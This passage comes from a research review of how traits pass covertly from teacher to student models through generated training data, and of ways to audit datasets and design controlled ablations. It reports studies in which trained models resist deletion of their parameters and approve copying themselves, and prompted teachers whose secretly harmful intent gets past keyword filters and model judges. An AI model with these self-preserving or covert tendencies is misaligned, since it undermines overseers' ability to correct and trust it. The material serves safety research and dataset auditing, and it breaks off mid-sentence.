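Hao and Ho's claim that these effects cannot come from the training data must be wrong if taken literally. The five variants of each model share the same settings and random seed and differ only in their data, so the data must somehow cause the differences between them. The claim that no training example expresses a preference is more defensible, but the review does not establish even that.

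The students are reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. To preserve this ability, Hao and Ho had each model, before training, write the reasoning for its own training examples. Opus 5 reviewed only the questions and answers. Neither the paper nor its appendix gives the prompt for the reasoning, mentions a filter on it, or states whether the models could see the definition as they wrote.

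If it was, each student trained on text from an identical model whose instructions included a self-conception, as in the owl experiment. Leaving out the definition would not have helped much if the model saw the finished answer, because the answer also states the self-conception. The reasoning might also contain something much more obvious, such as a remark that the model would rather not end.

The answers are a less likely source of hidden transmission. Opus 4.6 wrote them under a different definition for each arm, but none of the five students belongs to the Claude family, and sampled text usually carries traits only weakly between families. Every arm also has the same number of dialogues, built from the same seed questions by the same writer and reviewer. This rules out explanations that apply equally to every arm, such as extra training, talk about identity in general, or the ordinary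 character of Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 had passed on a general dislike of shutdown, that dislike should have appeared in all five variants.

A symmetric design does not control for anything that varied with the definition, including hidden traces of the definition, the unreviewed reasoning, and simple differences in vocabulary. The weights answers discuss a tensor that might cease to exist, and the test is about deleting every copy of the parameters. A student might have learned that losing parameters is grave without learning that it is its parameters. The same doubt applies to a later test in which each variant chose examples for training its successor. The variants gave their own self-conception a larger share in 67% to 88% of responses, but the options described the self-conceptions in words close to those of the training data.

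An ordinary inference, with no hidden signal, could also explain much of the effect. In human writing, people who describe what would end them usually want to avoid it. A model trained on such writing may make the same connection when it learns what would end it. This would be a mild case of odd generalization.

The copying results are harder to trace to the definitions, which never recommend making copies. Untrained models approved a pointless copy of themselves 15% of the time, compared with 42% to 53% for variants whose self-conception allows several selves at once. However, these variants' approval of copying an unrelated system also rose, from 0% to between 16% and 29%. Untrained gpt-oss-120b refused to answer in 28 of 32 attempts, which Hao and Ho count as not approving, so part of the rise may only reflect a new willingness to answer. In Gemma, approval of self-copying fell from 69%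 to 12% or less.

### Models pretrained from scratch

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from random weights, so these students could not be copies of their teachers. About 1% of the training text was invented documents about AIs facing high-stakes choices. The AIs choose well in one arm and badly in the other. Six models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the documents, which covered 2,671 of the test questions with about 2,800 documents per question in each arm.

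The researchers then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action. The percentages show how often they chose the bad one:

| Pretraining text | Questions covered by the documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

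The headline result, a fall from 45% to 9%, compares the arm about well-behaved AIs with a baseline that has no invented documents. The two arms with invented documents are much better matched, because they have the same writers, the same questions and about the same number of documents. The difference between them, 9% against 51%, is strong evidence that the AIs' choices matter.

Tice and colleagues gave all their models identical further training as assistants. Afterwards, the model that had trained on documents about badly behaved AIs chose the bad action less often than the baseline did. Documents about AI dilemmas may therefore make later safety training more effective even when the AIs in them choose badly. This effect could also explain part of the good documents' advantage over the baseline after that training. When the system prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour,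 the model trained on good documents chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the baseline.

Hidden transmission is a remote concern here because the documents describe good and bad conduct openly and at great length, which leaves little for a hidden signal to explain. There is still some basis for the concern. The two arms differ in provenance, since their writers had opposite instructions, and Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between separately initialised models.

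The similarity between the training text and the test is a closer concern. For every covered question, the training text included thousands of documents about a similar choice. The held-out questions come from different source texts, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format. Each run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, too many for the researchers to repeat any run with another random seed.

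### The same text at different times

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (August 2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, avoided most questions about wording by varying when the model sees a text. They gave Qwen3.5-35B-A3B part of a web document and a written constitution, and had it write a first-person reflection on the document's values. These reflections averaged 53 tokens, and the researchers inserted them into about a tenth of the pretraining documents for a model with 3 billion parameters.

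The reflections appeared throughout pretraining in one arm and only in the final stage of pretraining in another. All arms then had the same further training on 300,000 conversations. On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the first arm chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the second.

Both arms trained on the same tokens, so they match in wording, meaning and provenance. A hidden trait in the reflections would have been present in both arms' data, and could explain the gap only if early exposure made it more effective. The comparison does not isolate timing perfectly, because pretraining uses different learning rates at different stages. The annotated documents also appear a second time in the late arm, as context for the reflections.

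Minder and colleagues tested changes to the reflections on smaller models with 1.7 billion parameters. Third-person reflections and plain summaries did little to make a model follow the constitution. If hidden traces of the writer had caused the original effect, third-person reflections should have worked nearly as well, assuming Qwen wrote them with the same constitution in view. This evidence covers only constitution following, because all the main arms performed similarly on the moral dilemmas at the smaller size, which left little effect to explain.

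The study's weak point is its explanation, which the researchers call persona binding. The early reflections improved choices in the dilemmas when the later conversations also came from Qwen with the constitution in its prompt, but most of that advantage disappeared when the conversations used the original replies from public datasets. Minder and colleagues infer that the later training must attach the assistant to a persona the model already knows. But Qwen wrote both the reflections and the matching replies, so the student might have responded to Qwen's writing style as much as to the persona. Testing replies that express the same persona but come from another model would help separate the two effects.

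Another of their tests does support transmission through readable content. From the later training, they removed every conversation that cited particular articles of the constitution. Models with early reflections still cited the missing articles, at 21% of the usual rate on average, while models without reflections never did. Those citations must come from the content of the reflections.

### Students that write or score their own data

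Some character training deliberately uses shared weights. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) gave three small models personas such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. GLM 4.5 Air wrote the preferred replies with a persona's constitution in its system prompt, and the student wrote the rejected replies without it. Because the two sets of replies differ in both persona and manner, training on these pairs teaches the student to prefer GLM's manner as well as the persona.

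Each student then generated 12,000 reflections and conversations with itself and trained on them. Maiya and colleagues chose self-generated text partly because the owl study had found stronger transfer between models with a common origin. They designed the method to allow for hidden transmission, so a successful persona does not show that its readable description was enough to produce it.

The three students also became more alike, with the average correlation between their rankings of about 150 character traits rising from 0.44 to 0.87. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the intended personas. Some of it could have come from the students' shared teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, which also judged which traits they expressed.

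Reinforcement learning can remove the teacher's text altogether. In *When AI Says It Feels*, Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba (2026) rewarded small models for answering questions about themselves as if they had feelings, intentions and self-awareness. They trained comparison models with the sign of the rewards reversed, using the same questions, judge and random seeds. Every model learned from its own answers.

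The judge was the original version of the model being trained, so its scores are another possible route for hidden traits. Kim and Choi (2026) showed in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* that a judge's trait can reach a student through scores alone. Transfer stopped when they removed the difference in reward between judges, and they detected no transfer from a judge built on another model. Ishikawa and colleagues used the same judge in both arms, so a difference between judges cannot explain their results.

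Reversing the reward for one arm can double a confound. If the judge also scores enthusiastic or confident answers higher, one arm learns to give more of them and the other fewer, whereas with a neutral arm only the rewarded arm would shift. The comparison also cannot show which arm changed. The models rewarded for human-like answers did worse on a test of truthfulness than those trained on the reversed reward, but the reversed training could have made the latter more truthful.

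### How exposed each design is

None of these studies has shown that hidden transmission caused its result. The ratings below describe how easily hidden transmission could have occurred in each comparison, not how much did occur.

| Comparison | Writer of the differing text | Relation to the student | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues, with and without the added prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | same model | high |
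| Hao and Ho, answers | Claude Opus 4.6, with five definitions | different family | low |
| Hao and Ho, reasoning | the untrained student, under an unreported prompt | same model | high if the definition or answer was in view |
| Tice and colleagues, good and bad AIs | six models with opposite instructions | separately initialised | low |
| Minder and colleagues, early and late reflections | none, since the text is the same | separately initialised | very low |
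| Maiya and colleagues, self-written stage | the student after its first stage of training | same model | high, by design |
| Ishikawa and colleagues, opposite rewards | each student, scored by its original version | same model as judge | low for text, uncertain for scores |

A study can have a high rating even when hidden transmission is not the best explanation for its result. Kutasov and colleagues' design is among the most exposed to hidden transmission, but their data openly describes the good conduct being trained. Removing one rewrite also eliminated most of the benefit, even though a prompted teacher had still written the replies. Hidden transmission might account for a few of the 12 percentage points between their 15% and 3% arms, but it is unlikely to account for most of them.

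Hao and Ho's study is harder to judge because the reasoning could contain a hidden signal, a readable one that was overlooked, or both. Hao and Ho plan to release the 6,000 training dialogues. If the release includes the reasoning, anyone could easily check for a readable signal by searching for statements that a model wants to survive.

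## Checking the data before training

The easiest but weakest way to check two arms is to search a released dataset for telltale sentences, as anyone could do with Hao and Ho's dialogues. A laboratory can also compare the arms statistically, examine how the data affects a model's internals, or measure how well each arm fits a suspected system prompt. None of these checks requires training a student.

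### Reading the examples

In the prediction test by Ye and colleagues, machine-learning researchers were right 63% of the time, while a leading language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86% of the time. Each of the 25 researchers looked at nine datasets and predicted which of eight behaviours training on each would induce. The behaviours included resisting shutdown, acting distressed and answering as if in the nineteenth century. The researchers saw ten examples from each dataset and could open all 150. In one of the nine datasets, the examples openly showed the behaviour, and Ye and colleagues excluded four people who missed it. The other 21 made 168 predictions, typically spending 2.6 minutes on each.

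Guessing would have scored 50%, because most datasets induced several behaviours and any of them counted as correct. Ye and colleagues adopted this rule after the study. The original rule accepted only the behaviour that each dataset was supposed to induce. Under that rule, the researchers scored 21% and the model 57%, against 12.5% for guessing. The model was clearly better than the researchers under either rule, but its 86% under the later rule overstates its ability. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets induced. Giving that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 67% under the later rule, more than the researchers did.

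An ordinary laboratory has a harder task, because nobody gives it a list of eight behaviours that includes the right one. It should test for any specific side effect a reader predicts, but it has little reason to think there will be no side effects just because a reader expects none.

A capable model also failed to expose hidden transmission by reading the data. Hu and colleagues showed GPT-5.4-mini examples of a teacher's number lists and asked it to propose system prompts that might have produced them. Over 50 rounds, it saw how well its earlier proposals fitted the data. When the teacher's prompt restricted it to the digits 6 and 7, GPT-5.4-mini worked out the rule in all five runs. When the prompt described a love of some animal, GPT-5.4-mini never named the animal in 20 runs and mostly suggested formatting instructions.

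### Counting words and training a classifier

A statistical comparison can start with the length of the responses, the frequency of each word, and the share of responses that the filter rejected. These counts are sometimes enough to show that two sets differ. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) had the open model OLMo 3 answer everyday ethical questions, once with a system prompt about loving owls and once without. A keyword filter for animals, nature and trains removed 48% of the answers written with the owl prompt and 2% of the others. Of the answers that remained, 56% of those written with the owl prompt used the first person, compared with 4% of the others. Few of these answers would have looked odd on their own, but a pronoun count would have shown that the two sets did not match.

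A classifier can detect differences that nobody thought to count. The laboratory labels each row with its arm, trains the classifier on most of the rows, and measures how often it assigns the held-out rows to the right arm. If both arms answer the same prompts, the two answers to each prompt should be either both in the training rows or both in the held-out rows, because a classifier that memorises prompts would otherwise give misleading results. Repeating the procedure with shuffled labels shows what scores to expect by chance.

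A score well above chance shows that the arms differ, but not that the difference matters. The classifier should succeed on the complete arms of an ablation, since only one arm contains the ingredient under study. The test is more useful on the data that both arms are supposed to share. Even there, one teacher might put a full stop after every list, which would let a classifier separate the arms perfectly but probably not affect the student's values. Conversely, Van der Weijden and colleagues' panda numbers passed on a preference even though their classifier barely beat guessing.

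A score near chance is weak evidence too, because it shows only that this classifier found nothing in this many rows. A classifier that counts words cannot detect that a teacher's choice of number depends on the number before it. Judging rows one at a time also hides small differences that add up. Suppose two teachers include the number 347 in 10% and 12% of their rows. A classifier that knows only this does best by assigning rows with 347 to the second teacher and all other rows to the first, which is right 51% of the time. With 2,000 held-out rows, the standard error is 1.1 percentage points, so that score is indistinguishable from guessing. Yet if each teacher writes 10,000 rows, the expected difference in the number of their rows that contain 347 is about 4.5 standard deviations. Testing the classifier on groups of rows recovers much of this lost power.

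### Activations and gradients

A model's activations might reflect a difference between datasets that readers and simple classifiers miss. Hadley and Gultepe looked for such a difference in number sequences from teachers with animal preferences. They ran an ordinary copy of the model on 512 sequences from a steered teacher and 512 from a neutral one, and averaged its activations over each set. The difference between the averages had no detectable relation to the animal.

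The researchers then averaged the gradients, which show how the activations would have to change for the model to predict the sequences better. In data from steered teachers, the average gradients pointed partly towards the teacher's steering vector. The match was clear in Gemma and weaker in Llama. Using Gemma's average gradients as steering vectors moderately increased the model's preference for the animal. In data from teachers with a system prompt, neither the activations nor the gradients revealed anything about the animal.

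It makes sense that gradients did better than activations. Activations reflect what the text says, and a number like 412 has nothing to do with cats. Gradients also depend on which number the model would have predicted instead, and a teacher's bias shows up in the difference between the two numbers.

The failure on prompted teachers is a serious limitation, because system prompts are the usual way to make two arms differ. The gradients of such data must contain some information about the trait, since students acquire the trait by following them, but that information probably does not reduce to one average direction at one layer. Even the success with steered teachers depended on Hadley and Gultepe already having the correct vectors to compare the gradients with, and they acknowledge that they would probably not have identified the animals otherwise. A negative result from this audit therefore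 means very little unless the laboratory knows what direction to look for and has reason to think that the teacher's trait acts like a steering vector.

### Scoring the data under candidate prompts

A likelihood check also needs candidates, but these can be system prompts written in plain English. The laboratory takes the model that generated the data, puts one candidate prompt before each request, and adds up the log probabilities of the responses. It then does the same with another candidate. The prompt that makes the data more probable is the better explanation.

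The evidence accumulates quickly. On the number lists from Hu and colleagues, the generating prompt beat Qwen's default by 0.106 in average loss (0.410 against 0.516). If the unit is nats per token, 100 tokens favour the generating prompt by a factor of

e^(100 × 0.106) = e^10.6 ≈ 40,000

The researchers do not state the unit of their loss figures, and their formula treats a whole response as one item. But a loss of 0.410 for a whole response would mean that the model typically gave about a 66% probability to one exact list of supposedly random numbers. That is not believable, so the figures are almost certainly averages per token. The odds are still approximate, because the calculation ignores that the teacher left out its least likely tokens when sampling. A list of ten numbers takes some tens of tokens, so a few lists should usually be enough to tell which of the two prompts produced them.

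In an ablation, the laboratory often knows both prompts because it wrote them. Amram points out that the ratio of the two probabilities is then the most powerful statistic for distinguishing the sources, ignoring the effect of any later filtering. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

In this version of the check, the average log ratio estimates the KL divergence between the two teachers' responses, which measures how much the two students' training targets differ. If the total over every row is a small fraction of a nat, no test could reliably distinguish the datasets, and the prompts can have made almost no difference to the training. Few pairs of prompts will pass such a strict check, and failing it shows only that the arms differ, not whether a student would learn anything from the difference.

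The laboratory may not have access to the teacher's probabilities, especially if the teacher is a commercial model. Amram tested a substitute: a base model, which has had its general training on text but no training as an assistant. The input starts with a short description such as "The assistant loves owls", followed by the question and the answer. The score for an answer x to a question q is

Λ(x) = log P(x | description A, q) − log P(x | description B, q)

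where positive values favour description A. The method involves no training and no labelled examples. Amram added up the scores of 30 responses and measured how well the totals separated two sources. The measure was the AUC, the probability that a group of responses from source A gets a higher total than a group from source B, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For comparison, GPT-4.1 and the model that had written the responses were each shown the two candidate prompts and asked which one was behind each response.

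| Sources compared | Base model | Two models asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Loves owls or loves trains, number lists | 0.96 | 0.61 and 0.68 |
| Loves owls or loves eagles, number lists | 0.84 | 0.77 and 0.76 |
| Loves owls or no prompt, number lists | 0.70 | 0.02 and 0.21 |
| Secretly wants to harm the user or no prompt, text | 0.94 | 0.36 and 0.48 |
| Secretly wants to harm or to befriend the user, text | 0.88 | at most 0.64 |
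| Secretly wants to harm or to befriend the user, number lists | 0.52 | 0.33 and 0.45 |

With a single number list, the AUC for owls against trains was 0.62. The rise to 0.96 is about what one would expect from adding up 30 independent pieces of weak evidence.

The prompts about secret harm also told the model to behave helpfully because it had no opportunity to act. Amram discarded answers that a keyword filter or a model judge flagged as suspicious. The remaining answers look like ordinary advice about group assignments and confidential documents. A laboratory would have missed this mismatch if it had relied on a model to tell whether the two arms looked different.

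The AUC of 0.02 means that the model separated the two sources almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. This is a failure for an investigator who does not know where the responses came from. A laboratory comparing the arms of its own ablation knows the source of each response, so it should treat 0.02 as being as strong a sign of mismatch as 0.98.

The base model does not have to come from the teacher's family. A Qwen base model distinguished OLMo's secretly harmful answers from its unprompted ones with an AUC of 0.82. Qwen's assistant version reached only 0.61, even though it scored the answers using the same system prompts that OLMo had received. Amram speculates that base models from different families are more alike than the assistants built from them.

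The main weakness is that the check depends on having the right hypothesis. A general description of an assistant with a hidden intention separated the secretly harmful answers from the unprompted ones with an AUC of 0.95. But it also perfectly separated the owl lover's answers from the unprompted ones, although the owl prompt mentions no hidden intention. It seems to have mostly detected the presence of a system prompt. A general description can therefore help find a mismatch, but not identify what the mismatch is.

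The scores also overstate the evidence, so their size is unreliable. Amram could correct this only by sampling from the tested model under each hypothesis. All these results come from models with about 7 billion parameters whose traits came from a system prompt, so they may not carry over to traits that a teacher acquired through training. A score near zero means that the data favours neither description, but it does not rule out differences that neither description mentions.

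### Recovering a prompt with SALVE

Hu and colleagues developed a method that does not require a list of candidates. They called it SALVE, for Search-Aided Latent Verbalization, and published it in September 2026. It rests on their proof that, under idealised conditions, no system prompt fits the data better than the one that generated it. If so, searching for the best-fitting prompt should lead to something like the original. The difficulty is that the number of possible prompts is astronomically large. SALVE deals with this in three steps:

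1. **Soft prompt.** The model's weights stay fixed. In place of a system prompt, the researchers insert 128 vectors, which start as random numbers and need not correspond to any words. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors until the model predicts the dataset as well as possible.
2. **Verbalization.** With the vectors still in place, the researchers ask the same model to repeat its system prompt, using requests such as "Please repeat your system prompt exactly." The model often answers with fluent text that describes what the vectors do. Sometimes it produces only a stock phrase about being a helpful assistant.
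3. **Beam search.** To make the second step more reliable, the researchers build the text one sentence at a time. They sample 16 possible next sentences for each of four partial prompts, test all 64 results as real system prompts on 256 training examples, and keep the four with the lowest loss. After 12 rounds they take the best prompt found at any point.

The researchers ran SALVE five times on each of four sets of number lists, generated by Qwen teachers prompted to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of the 20 runs. One prompt from the cat data described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The recovered prompts had an average loss of 0.437, about three quarters of the way from the default prompt's loss to the true prompt's. With the recovered prompts as system prompts, Qwen named the animal 88% of the time, compared with 98% under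 the true prompts and 5% under the default. Each run took about an hour and a half on one high-end graphics processor.

Seven other prompt-search methods never produced a prompt that named the animal. Several found strings that fitted the data much better than the default prompt, but the strings were gibberish, so nobody could read the information in them. An earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17 of 20 runs, so that step seems to matter more than the beam search, at least for number lists. The earlier method's best-fitting prompt for the owl data praised cats, which shows that a recovered prompt can be fluent and fit well but still be wrong.

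The researchers also used SALVE to recover traits from data that had barely changed the two Llama students. A positive result therefore shows that a trait has left a trace in the data, but not that a student will acquire it. In an ablation, a positive result is a good reason to regenerate the data or add a control, but it is not enough to reject the ablation's findings.

Under favourable conditions, failing to detect a trait in the data is some evidence that students will not learn it from that data. When Hu and colleagues mixed a biased teacher's number lists with neutral ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the proportion of biased lists where students began to favour it. But all the data came from one model with short prompts about animals, and the researchers trained the students in only one way.

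The method did much worse when the teacher had a steering vector instead of a system prompt. Only 22 of 108 runs returned a prompt that named the animal. In another 36, the search had such a prompt among its candidates but returned one that fitted better. The count of 22 is generous because it includes any prompt containing the animal's name, such as a questionnaire about whether owners should have their dogs neutered. Hadley and Gultepe found the opposite with gradients, which gave some information about steered teachers but none about prompted ones. A laboratory that does not know how its teacher acquired a trait would benefit from trying both methods.

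SALVE can work on ordinary prose too. Hu and colleagues applied it to preference data that they had selected to pass on sycophancy or misalignment. A second model read each recovered prompt and made five guesses about how training on the data would change a student. On average, the guesses included the right trait 62% of the time for sycophancy and 74% for misalignment. On randomly selected data, the score was close to zero except in one run that returned an empty prompt, from which the second model guessed sycophancy in four of ten attempts. Some recovered prompts also contained invented details, such as the line "I'm very judgmental about carbs" in a prompt that told the assistant to say only nice things about people.

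Hu and colleagues tested only datasets they had built to have a hidden effect, and they warn that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most prominent features. The second limitation is a problem for character training because the most prominent feature of the invented laboratory's 5,000 conversations is good behaviour. The best-fitting prompt would probably describe a well-behaved assistant, whatever else the teacher had passed on. Comparing the prompts that SALVE recovers from each arm would help, but the strong features the arms share could still mask a weak difference.

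### Where the network carries the trait

All these checks look for traces of a trait in the data. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) found that the ability to predict before training that a student will acquire the trait depends on which part of the network carries it.

The main test used a score called coverage:

coverage = cos(student's first update, teacher's change in weights)

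Coverage measures whether the first training step would move the student in the direction that the teacher moved when it acquired the trait. In a small digit-recognition network that learned from random noise, coverage almost perfectly separated the kinds of noise that produced transfer from those that did not, with an AUC of 0.997 across 54 kinds.

Madl then tested language models, using teachers trained to favour one token, such as "seven". The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token except that one, yet its probability of producing that token still rose from less than 0.01% to about 50% in Pythia-410M. The final layer of a language model has a row of weights for each token, and tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar rows. Learning the teacher's raised probabilities for "eight" and "nine" therefore raised the probability of "seven" as well. When Madl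 also removed the 100 most similar tokens from training, that probability fell to 3%, while removing 100 unrelated tokens had no effect. A filter that deletes only the name of a trait can evidently leave most of the signal in the data.

Coverage predicted this kind of transfer poorly. Across 50 favoured tokens per model, its AUC was 0.94 in Pythia-1B but 0.49 in Qwen, no better than chance. Even the good result in Pythia was misleading, because when the student started from a separately trained version of Pythia, coverage fell from 0.29 to 0.07 but the student acquired the preference slightly more strongly. Separately trained models develop similar rows in their final layers, so the trait could transfer without shared starting weights. Treating low coverage as a sign of safety would have been wrong in all eight of Madl's comparisons.

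Most of these students trained on probabilities, which make transfer easier. The effect on Pythia was nearly as large when the student trained on only the teacher's top choice at each position. It was far smaller with number sequences generated by the teacher, where the favoured digit's probability rose from about 0.015% to 1.7%.

Madl found a third pattern with a more complex trait, a teacher's trained tendency to agree with users' false claims. The student acquired about 63% of this tendency even though Madl excluded words of agreement and correction from its training. The layers before the final one carried the trait, as in the digit network, but coverage was only about 0.06, too low to give a usable threshold. Madl concludes that no screen run before training has proved reliable for any naturally occurring form of transfer in the study, and that a screen applied to the wrong kind of trait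 gives false assurance.

Coverage is also undefined in matched-content ablations where the teacher received its trait from a system prompt, because it is calculated from the change in the teacher's weights, and a system prompt does not change them.

A laboratory can reduce the risk of false assurance by testing the check itself. It could give the teacher a known trait, have it write another copy of the shared data, and see whether the check detects the trait. The planted trait should resemble the suspected one in kind, strength and how the teacher is given it. For example, SALVE succeeded in 18 of 20 runs with prompted teachers but 22 of 108 with steered ones, so the first result would have been a poor guide to the second.

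## Control designs and checks after training

Once a laboratory has planted a known trait in a teacher, it can also train students on that teacher's text. This takes more work than inspecting the data, but it measures what the students learn.

### Crossing the content with the teacher

The most informative design has four arms. Suppose the invented laboratory measures how often a model admits its own mistakes. It varies both the content, by including the self-description in the training text or leaving it out, and the teacher, which writes the text with either the self-description in its system prompt or no system prompt. The rates in this table are invented.

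| Teacher | Text without the self-description | Text with the self-description |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 30% | 44% |
| Self-description in the system prompt | 36% | 50% |

A laboratory that prompted the teacher only when writing the self-description arm would compare 50% with 30% and attribute the whole 20-point difference to the self-description. The other two arms make it possible to separate the effects of content and prompting. The content adds 14 points with either teacher, and prompting the teacher adds 6 points with either kind of text. The interaction, (50 − 44) − (36 − 30), is zero, so the two effects add up to 20 points. If the rate for self-descriptions from the prompted teacher were 58% instead of 50%, the content would add 14 points with the unprompted teacher and 22 with the prompted one, and no single number would describe its effect.

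### Why the mixed arms are hard to build

For the 36% arm, a teacher with the self-description in its prompt has to write text that doesn't contain it. This requires a filter, which can distort the data. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) asked teachers with a favourite animal to continue lists of human names. The teacher whose favourite was the lion wrote 150,000 lists, of which 24,857 had the right format. A model judge then rejected any list with even a subtle reference to lions, which left 5,590. It removed the names Lionel and Leo most often, but it also removed Alison.

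After the format check, 31,339 of the neutral teacher's lists remained, and the paper gives no count for a judge filter on them. Training sets were capped at 10,000 lists, so the lion student probably trained on about half as many as the control student. Fewer examples would more likely weaken a preference than create one, so this difference doesn't undermine the finding that preferences transfer. In a four-arm design, though, it would bias the estimate of the teacher's effect. Applying the same filter to every arm and keeping only the requests whose answers pass in all of them would avoid most of this bias.

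The 44% arm has the opposite problem, because a neutral teacher cannot write a self-description unless it is told what to include. A person could write the passages, or the neutral teacher could paraphrase finished ones. But paraphrasing puts the self-description in the teacher's context, where it may influence the teacher much as a system prompt would.

Gisler and colleagues ran an experiment close to this design. Neutral and animal-loving teachers paraphrased sentences that were either unrelated to animals or hostile to the favored animal. Compared with the neutral teacher, the dolphin-loving teacher raised its student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points with unrelated sentences and 18.1 with hostile ones. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. The teacher's effect therefore hardly depended on what the sentences said.

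However, the hostile content seems to have had no effect of its own. After training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of insults to dolphins, the student chose dolphins 34.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that training on paraphrases does little to change a model's preferences. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether a strong content effect and a strong teacher effect would add together.

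### PersonaFactory's regenerated arm

In another four-arm experiment, the two factors interacted strongly. Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *PersonaFactory*, rewrote users' messages in the voices of invented people and had a model write new replies. They then fine-tuned an open model, Apertus-v1.5-8B, on four versions of the same 79,817 conversations. The scores are for IFEval, a test of whether a model follows explicit instructions, averaged over three training runs:

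| User messages | Original replies | New replies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Restyled | 64.1% | 69.7% |

Restyling the messages lowered the result by 3.8 points with the original replies and raised it by 4.6 points with new ones. The 95% intervals for these two effects do not overlap, so the interaction of 8.4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The average effect of restyling is only 0.4 points, which would wrongly suggest that restyling makes no difference.

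Both mixed arms have defects. In one, the restyled messages are paired with replies written for the original wording. In the other, the new replies to the original messages are very long, with a median of 2,618 characters, compared with 1,131 for the original replies and 956 for the replies to restyled messages. Models replying to restyled messages also had a system prompt describing the invented person, which the researchers removed before training. Some of the 4.6 points may therefore come from shorter replies or a differently instructed teacher. Hidden transmission is a smaller concern because Gemma and Ministral models wrote the replies, and the student was neither a Gemma nor a Ministral model.

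The regenerated control was still useful. On real user prompts, two model judges preferred the student trained on the fully rewritten conversations to the student trained on the original ones in about 55% of comparisons, after a correction for length. When Doan and colleagues replaced the original conversations with the regenerated control, one judge preferred the student trained on the fully rewritten conversations 53.8% of the time and the other 46.5%. Part of the advantage over the original data may have come from having a different model write the replies.

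### What the simpler controls rule out

Most laboratories will use fewer arms or a cheaper substitute. Each of the common controls removes some explanations for a gap and leaves others.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral teacher, with the same model and requests but no trait | the format, the filter and fine-tuning in general | having any system prompt at all |
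| Placebo teacher, fine-tuned on similar text without the trait | general changes that fine-tuning causes in a teacher | other differences between the trait text and the placebo text |
| Regenerated control arm, with one model writing both arms | differences between the models that wrote the arms | different instructions, inputs and reply lengths |
| One third model rewriting both arms | much of the original wording | the choice and order of ideas, and the rewriter's response to different content |
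| Teacher from another family | most transmission that depends on shared weights | readable style, and weaker transfer between families |
| Swapped pairings, with two teachers each writing both arms | any constant difference between the teachers | effects specific to one teacher writing one kind of content |
| Several independently generated datasets per arm | luck in what the teacher happened to write | every systematic difference |

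A neutral teacher's prompt needs more care than it usually gets. Gisler and colleagues gave their neutral teacher no system prompt, so their comparison includes any effect of telling a teacher to love something. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared teachers that loved two colours with a closer control, whose prompt began "You love two colors" but never named the colours.

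In one case study, the choice of control reversed the result. The researchers added vermilion to a teacher's list of three favourite colours, which began with red, and the student's log probability of answering "red" rose by 1.48 nats. When a control teacher went from loving three unnamed colours to loving four, its student's log probability of answering "red" rose by 2.53 nats, a roughly twelvefold increase in the typical probability. The preference for red therefore fell relative to the controls. Each figure rests on single training runs, so much of the difference could be chance, which is also a reason not to rely on a single control student.

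A placebo teacher is the counterpart for traits that come from fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues made theirs by training the same base model on invented documents that never mentioned animals. In a tighter test, they kept the documents about bears but removed the statements of preference from a growing share of them. Transfer fell steadily and became negligible once all the statements were gone, so the documents' general style and subject could not have caused it. A laboratory whose teacher trained on a constitution could run the same test by deleting only the sentences about what the model is.

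A third model that rewrites both arms may add a trait of its own, as the paraphrasing teachers did in Gisler and colleagues' experiment. If the model gets the same neutral instructions for both arms, that trait should mostly cancel out. The experiment did not test whether rewriting erases the first writer's trait. Changing the teacher's model family also helps but does not always prevent transfer. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer from Qwen to Nemotron, while Tang and colleagues found weak transfer between other families.

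Swapped pairings work even when nobody knows how the teachers differ. In the invented example, the original pairing compares 50% with 30%, a gap of 20 points. The swapped pairing compares 44% with 36%, a gap of 8 points. The effect of the content is the average of the two gaps, 14 points, and the effect of the teacher is half the difference between them, 6 points. The story experiments that swapped bees and crows between characters used the same logic.

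### How many datasets to generate

Because results vary more between generated datasets than between training runs, as Nief and colleagues found, repeated training on one dataset is a poor use of compute. With D datasets in an arm and T training runs on each, the variance of the arm's average is

σ²_data / D + σ²_training / (D × T)

If results vary with a standard deviation of 5 points between datasets and 2 points between training runs, five runs on a single dataset give a standard error of 5.1 points. One run on each of five datasets reduces this to 2.4 points with the same amount of training.

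With five datasets in each of the four arms, the average effects of the content and of the teacher would each have a standard error of 2.4 points. The interaction would have a standard error of 4.8 points because it is a difference between differences. With these twenty training runs, the laboratory could probably detect the teacher's 6-point effect but could easily miss an 8-point interaction. Finding no significant interaction would therefore be weak support for treating the content and teacher effects as separate.

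### A trait can land somewhere else

Even a perfect set of arms will miss a hidden effect if the laboratory tests for the wrong behaviour. Zhao and Zhong, in October 2026, showed how often this could happen. Each of their teachers loved one of 30 colours, animals or cities. They trained a student on each teacher's output and scored it on all 30 answers in that category, using

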